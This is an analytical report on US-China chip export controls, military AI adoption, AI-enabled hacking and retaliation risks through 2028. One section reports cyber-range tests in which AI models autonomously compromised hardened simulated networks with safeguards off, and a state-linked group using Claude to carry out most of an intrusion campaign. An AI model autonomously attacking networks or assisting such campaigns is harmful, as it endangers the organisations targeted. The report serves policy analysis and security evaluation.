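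Procurement records show that China's military buys commercial AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, though the big state-owned defence groups were still the leading suppliers. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese patents, research papers and procurement records and found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could support combat troops by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

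Anthropic goes further, saying that the army is using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. Tenders and trade-fair exhibits show only what the army wants to buy and what suppliers hope to sell, and Reuters could not establish how much of the technology was in service. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but that speed is useful only if the assessments are sound.

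DeepSeek is popular for military use because an army can run an open-weight model on a closed network and adapt it without telling the developer. An army also does not need the world's best model for this.

The United States has used AI in its military for longer than China has. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone video, which grew into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence. A 2024 Georgetown study by Emelia Probasco found that an army corps using Maven could do its targeting work with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff could use Google's Gemini.

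American forces can also lose access to a leading model for reasons unrelated to China. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase the products out, which suggests that its staff already relied on them heavily. Anthropic challenged the order in court.

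### Weeks or decades

Anthropic says that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, hacking or controlling swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability in "weeks, not years". Ding replies in ChinAI that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so through communication, transport and logistics more than through eye-catching weapons. If AI follows the same course, a better model in 2028 will add little to either side's fighting strength that year.

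For evidence, Anthropic discusses the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing military equipment has shrunk to weeks. Ding does not dispute this but argues that people have exaggerated AI's part in it. The available figures for 2024 partly support both views. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that drones that steered themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled drones. Yet although Ukraine was fighting for survival, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year, or 0.5%, had AI on board.

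Much of the disagreement over timing comes from measuring different steps. Once drones have suitable computers and a way to receive updates, engineers can install a better model in days. Anthropic's "weeks" is a fair description of that update, but not of the work that has to come first. Fitting a fleet with those computers, training the crews and learning to trust the results takes years. Maven took about seven years to produce the gain that Probasco measured.

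Slow adoption does not by itself cancel an American lead. If the best American model is 12 months ahead and both armies need three years to put a new ability into service, the United States still gets there 12 months earlier, just as it would if both needed three weeks. The lead disappears only if China is at least a year faster at adoption. Anthropic worries about this because China could direct civilian companies to serve the army.

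In a forthcoming *Security Studies* paper, Ding finds that China is significantly behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry. Ding also thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private firms to adopt cloud computing. Both findings concern earlier technologies, and China's manufacturing strength could give it an advantage in cheap drones that Ding's comparison would miss. For office work such as intelligence analysis, Ding's evidence makes it less likely that China's military could adopt AI faster by drawing on civilian industry, with or without tight chip controls.

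### Hacking, where months matter most

Cyber operations avoid most of these delays. The weapon is software, so nobody has to build a factory or retrain a division, and a model that finds a new flaw can be useful the same day. Anthropic's claim of "weeks" is most plausible for this kind of use.

AI models' ability to take control of company networks without human help grew quickly in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That network was hardened, and its builders had not planted a way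 in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never compromised it.

The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, models went from a first success against the easy network to consistent success against the hard one in less than eight months. In earlier British tests, open-weight Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that lag holds, a Chinese laboratory could match December's result by the middle of 2027, though it might not publish the model.

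Compute is not much of an obstacle at $168 a run, since a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. Chip controls help mainly by delaying a state's own model, and the state can avoid that delay by using someone else's. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Customer checks at American laboratories, unlike chip licences, could have stopped that campaign.

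Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Ding concedes there is some truth in this. Chinese regulations require companies to report software flaws to the government, so a laboratory might have to share the flaws such a model finds. But ChinAI cites a study that calls the rules unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw must be, and doubts that the ministry in charge could handle the volume. A laboratory with a strong enough model would presumably get special attention regardless of the regulations.

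The same models also help defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Ding finds this partly reassuring because the work also showed that many of their systems were already fairly well hardened. Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Whether better AI models help attackers or defenders probably depends on the target. Firefox has skilled maintainers, and its users receive fixes automatically, so better models are likely to help a browser's defenders within a year. A water company may run control equipment whose maker no longer exists, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to update it. Better models mostly help attackers against old industrial equipment, because flaws become easier to find while the equipment remains as expensive to replace as before.

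The value of a lead in hacking is the time it gives defenders to make repairs. Commey models a developer that gives selected defenders a new model first. If adversaries need *L* months on average to get a comparable one, defenders need *D* months on average to deploy their protection, and the developer makes no public release in the meantime, the chance that the defenders finish first is:

*L ÷ (L + D)*

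| Adversaries' average delay | Defenders need 3 months | Defenders need 6 months | Defenders need 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| 8 months | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| 12 months | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 24 months | 89% | 80% | 67% |

Only the ratio of the adversaries' lag to the defenders' repair time matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the lag. If defenders need six months and adversaries are eight months behind, about the lag expected under transactional controls, the defenders have a 57% chance of finishing first. Tightening the chip controls until the lag reached 12 months would raise that chance to 67%, while finishing repairs in three months would raise it to 73%.

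The percentages are only illustrative, because the formula leaves out failed fixes and leaked models. The comparison still helps a government decide where to focus, because faster fixes also protect against criminals, North Korea and anyone who gets an American model by fraud.

Commey also shows how restriction can backfire. In the model's baseline, well-funded adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders without access to it take 1.43 years. Small companies and volunteer programmers would be exposed for the four and a half months or so in between. Those rates are assumptions, but any policy that limits strong models to a few users faces this problem, including the American laboratories' own policies.

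### What Trump and Xi agreed about human involvement

On November 20, 2026, the day after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military uses of AI. He described the understanding in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (Reuters, via AsiaOne).

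The first promise would cover a drone that chooses among targets after losing contact with its pilot, but the last would not, as long as a person had ordered the mission. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve each of a hundred targets is involved in the decisions but hardly makes them.

Neither of the Chinese accounts, both from Xinhua, mentions military decisions, so what the public knows of the arrangement's wording comes from Bessent. In Xinhua's English report, Xi asks for AI to always remain under human control. The longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump named superintelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

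In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower and firmer commitment when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen meetings offered a chance to build on it. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement promising a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists the statement's other main points as reform of the United Nations, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court, with no mention of AI. The statement sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

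Compliance with even a precise text would be hard to verify, because a software update can change whether a drone waits for a human order or acts without one. The understanding may still do some good if it gives officers on both sides a reason to insist on human approval, but it doesn't give either government grounds to count on the other's restraint.

### Whether a long lead deters or provokes

Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. The general argument for deterrence is similar, in that a government has less reason to start a conflict it expects to lose. A clear American lead would leave Beijing in less doubt about the outcome than near-parity would.

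The argument assumes that Beijing expects the US lead to stay tolerable. If Chinese leaders thought it would soon let the United States disable their nuclear forces or command networks, they would see waiting as worse than acting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that a state in that position would sabotage its rival's AI projects, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The authors think fear of such sabotage could restrain both sides. But sabotage could also start a war, particularly if the victim mistook it for the opening of a larger attack.

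How dangerous a US lead would be depends on whether militaries take weeks or decades to adopt new AI abilities. A lead of about a year would not be enough to design, build and deploy a system for tracking every Chinese missile launcher, so if adoption is slow, Beijing has time to respond and little reason to strike first. If new abilities reach the field in weeks, a 12-month lead is a large advantage, and a rival has more reason to fear it. Anthropic's claim that adoption is fast therefore strengthens its case for getting ahead, but also makes it harder to argue that getting ahead is safe.

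China could respond more slowly and less dangerously by building more nuclear weapons, so that some would survive any attack. Trump told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy" on this. Satellite pictures showed new Chinese missile silos in 2021, before the first broad chip controls, so AI did not start the build-up. But a widening American lead in AI would give Beijing another reason to continue it. Talks could help, though they break down easily. The two countries last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and according to the Arms Control Association, China did not continue the talks because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

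Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Some analysts argue that this protects the island, because China would suffer too if the factories stopped. Tight controls weaken that protection, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose in a shutdown. American developers would lose nearly all their new chips.

Stopping the factories would still be a slow way for China to catch up. Suppose the United States has 120 units of installed compute and China has 10, the 12x gap in Rhodium Group's tight scenario. If American growth stopped and China added three units a year, roughly in proportion to Huawei's current output, the gap would still be 7.5x after two years. In practice, TSMC's plants in Arizona would keep making some chips for American buyers, and China's factories would probably lose the foreign parts and servicing they rely on.

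Capturing Taiwan's chip plants would help China even less. They depend on a constant supply of foreign chemicals, software and spare parts, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. China would also lose its main export markets in a war over Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics estimated would cost the world about $10 trillion.

Beijing's decision in 2026 to hold back H200s that Washington was willing to sell also suggests that it does not consider the chip shortage desperate. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and by the Chinese account Trump replied that it does not support Taiwan's independence. Neither readout links Taiwan to chips. Beijing's claim to the island is far older than AI, and the political and military balance is likely to matter more to any decision on war before 2028 than whether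 chip controls are tight or loose. Tight controls probably increase the risk of war slightly by removing one reason for restraint.

| Use or risk by 2028 | Tight controls | Transactional controls | Mixed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models on drones | Almost no effect, because the chips are too weak to be controlled | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Intelligence analysis and planning | China can run the models it needs, but they are about a year behind | The models are seven or eight months behind; secret work stays on Chinese-owned chips | Between the two, with smuggled chips available for secret work |
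| Large cyber operations | Defenders have about a year to make repairs, if China cannot use American models | Defenders have seven or eight months | Defenders' time depends on how well laboratories stop fraud and distillation |
| Weapons research | The largest direct effect, mostly on weapons that would appear after 2028 | Licensed H200s help with simulation; rented chips free Chinese-owned ones for the army | Depends on how many H200s Beijing admits and how many chips smugglers deliver |
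| Pressure on Taiwan's chip plants | Slightly greater, because China would lose less if they stopped | Slightly less, because Chinese firms would also lose chips | Little change from 2026 |

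## Whether either regime can last until 2028

All the estimates for 2028 assume that Washington keeps the same policy for about two years. Since January 2025, its policy on chips for China has not gone a full year without a major change.

Tight controls have to hold almost without interruption, because a later ban cannot take back chips that have already reached China. If Beijing let in all 879,000 chips that Washington had approved by the end of May, and each counted as one H100, they would add about 30% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. The transactional regime also needs continuity, because Chinese firms will avoid relying on American compute if they expect to lose it.

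### China's means of retaliation

Minerals are Beijing's strongest means of retaliation. China had 91% of the world's rare earth refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Rare earths go into the magnets in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. Gallium and germanium go into radar and fibre optics, and antimony into ammunition. Because exporters need a licence, China's commerce ministry can hurt foreign buyers by processing applications slowly.

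The ministry has repeatedly answered American measures this way. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, the ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Within two months, some car factories had stopped for lack of parts.

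The clearest test came that autumn, when Chinese retaliation stopped one tightening of the controls only weeks after it began. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. On October 9, China announced that it would require licences for five more rare earths and for many foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The Chinese rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule and subjected buyers who made advanced chips to extra review. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but after he met Xi on October 30, each government suspended its new rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the American suspension to January 10, 2027.

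| Means | How Beijing has used it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Licences for seven kinds from April 2025, and much wider controls announced that October | The seven still need licences; Beijing has suspended the wider controls until January 10, 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | Ban on exports to the United States from December 2024 | Beijing has suspended the general ban until January 27, 2027, but still bans sales to US military users |
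| Action against American firms | Preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia and an investigation of Qualcomm, both in autumn 2025 | The White House said in November 2025 that Beijing would end its investigations of American chip companies |
| Purchasing bans | No H20s or RTX Pro 6000Ds in 2025, few H200s in 2026, and almost no American soybeans for part of 2025 | Beijing has promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028, and can stop |

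As Triolo wrote for the Asia Society, China's retaliation with minerals has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. China's leverage will shrink as other countries build refineries and magnet factories. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, to help pay for a large magnet plant due to open in 2028. Until then, American manufacturers will remain exposed to Chinese export restrictions.

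### The truce after the November rule

On November 17, 2026, the day after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). CNN reported that some American officials expected Beijing to wait until Trump had left China before responding (carried by ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026).

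Five days after the Shenzhen summit, the ministry instead extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. The researcher Zhou Mi, quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), called this a sign of goodwill. But the new suspension lasts two months, down from a year for the previous one, so Beijing avoided a confrontation while keeping the threat of restoring the ban soon. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the new suspension roughly matches the timing of the trade truce.

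The truce, negotiated in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, runs until January 10, 2027. It now includes a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no start date. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blames the latest curbs on divisions within Trump's administration and so has reason to protect its relationship with the president. Harsh retaliation would help the officials who want tighter controls.

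### Treasury, Commerce and Nvidia

The November rule resulted from one of those divisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for it, while the Commerce Department resisted for some time, according to CNN. Bessent also confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over the delay in acting against Megaspeed. Trump said that one of the two wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blow-up", and that he would decide himself.

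Commerce still decides on licences and investigates violations, so how strictly the rule is applied will depend on whose view prevails in the next dispute over it. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If they are accurate, Nvidia had considerable influence over enforcement.

Nvidia still has access to the White House. Jensen Huang was out of his job for less than two weeks, and Trump called him twice in that time. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

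Huang later made a weaker argument, however. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he still argued for building the world's AI on American technology, but said the United States should get the best chips first and that Nvidia would comply with any policy the government set. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, formed a board committee on export controls and introduced software to help detect smuggling.

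The admission puts pressure on the administration to tighten controls. Four days before the hearing, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, Tao reported. Huang did not say, however, which chips the smugglers had taken.

### What Congress can make permanent

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, but tighter controls have support in both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying of chip sales to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of national security. From January, Democrats will control hearings, subpoenas and the first drafts of agency budgets,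 but they will still need many Republican votes to override a veto.

An analysis from the think tank CEPA describes a White House that thinks it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, and a Congress that still believes in denying China technology. It also notes that a Supreme Court ruling has limited the president's power to impose sweeping tariffs. That could make export controls more attractive to Trump as a substitute, but also more valuable as something to trade away.

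The outgoing Congress may limit the president's choices before the new one meets. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text contains the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

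Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Trump could veto this one, as he did in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto in nine days. If he signs it in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about the end of June 2028. That would rule out large direct sales of the best chips for most of the time when they could affect the 2028 balance.

The bill alone would not produce Rhodium's tight scenario. Its sales ban leaves out the H200 and would not stop Chinese firms from renting chips from American cloud companies. It is also easier for Congress to require BIS to track chips than to make officials investigate what they find.

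The new majority could also affect the American side of the compute gap. Rhodium notes that the election took place amid a growing backlash against data centres. If Democrats tighten chip controls but also slow data centre construction at home, the slower construction could offset part of the controls' effect on the gap.

### Whether allies follow

Allies have usually followed Washington, but late and only in part. After American pressure, Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list in June 2025. None of them stopped all equipment sales to China, which accounted for about a third of ASML's system revenue in 2025.

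The MATCH Act would replace this bargaining with a threat to apply American law. On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to it at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own interest because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply essential parts for ASML's machines.

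European governments also fear Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order that November. After that experience, it will hesitate to order ASML to stop servicing machines in China.

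South Korea is less able to refuse. Samsung and SK Hynix, which together make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, also run factories in China and need American permission to bring equipment into them. In 2025 Washington withdrew their standing permission and later replaced it with annual licences, so it can reconsider every year.

ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States can probably compel the allies to comply if it is willing to accept the diplomatic damage. But European resistance makes a long grace period or a negotiated compromise likely. Either could delay the bill's limits on servicing until too late to matter in 2028.

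### The muddled path and its costs

Six days before the defence bill's text came out, Rhodium judged that a muddled path was the most likely outcome. The bill makes sales of the best chips less likely, but it leaves enough undecided for that judgement to remain sound. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would limit sales of the most sophisticated chips but keep selling less advanced American products.

The main drawback, in Rhodium's view, is that Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance while the stakes rise with each step towards full recursive self-improvement. Chinese firms have to plan for a complete cut-off because US policy has changed so often. The United States therefore pushes them towards Huawei much as tight controls would, but smuggling and occasional licences prevent the full compute gap that tight controls would create. Washington also gives up most of the revenue and leverage that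 supervised rentals might bring.

Mixed controls also make it riskier for American laboratories to slow down, as Amodei wants them to. They might accept limits because they expect a long lead, then lose that lead if a trade deal reopens China's supply of chips.

A mixed policy also has advantages, which help explain why Washington keeps returning to it. From November 2025, the truce kept China's minerals controls suspended while the United States continued to withhold its best chips. A mixed policy can also change as evidence about AI comes in. Its weakness is that a president can change it for reasons unrelated to AI, such as soybean trade or a summit.

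### Dates that could change the policy

Most of the known deadlines fall within a few weeks of one another in early 2027, so a dispute over one could easily spread to the others. For example, the comment period on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s November rule closes about a week after the truce expires. The rule is already in force, and BIS can amend it after the comment period but has no deadline for issuing a final version.

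| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Final votes on the defence bill; Trump and Xi due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Whether Trump signs the bill, and whether he offers Xi any relief from the new rule |
| December 17, 2026 | The Senate Banking Committee wants Lutnick to testify and has authorised a subpoena if he refuses | Who will control licensing |
| Early January 2027 | The new Congress meets | Investigations, and money for enforcement |
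| January 10, 2027 | The trade truce and the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and wider rare-earth controls expire | A long extension, another short one, or retaliation |
| About January 18, 2027 | Comments on the November rule close | Changes to the compute threshold or the list of countries |
| January 27, 2027 | China's suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban expires | Whether Beijing carries out its threat |
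| February 17, 2027 | Data centres that already serve Chinese firms need licences | How many BIS grants, and to whom |
| Autumn 2027 | The Chinese Communist Party holds its next congress | New leaders or targets for self-reliance |
| About the end of June 2028 | Earliest end of the Blackwell ban, if Trump signs it in late December 2026 | Renewal, or pressure to resume sales |
| November 7, 2028 | US presidential election | Campaign promises; the winner takes office in January 2029 |
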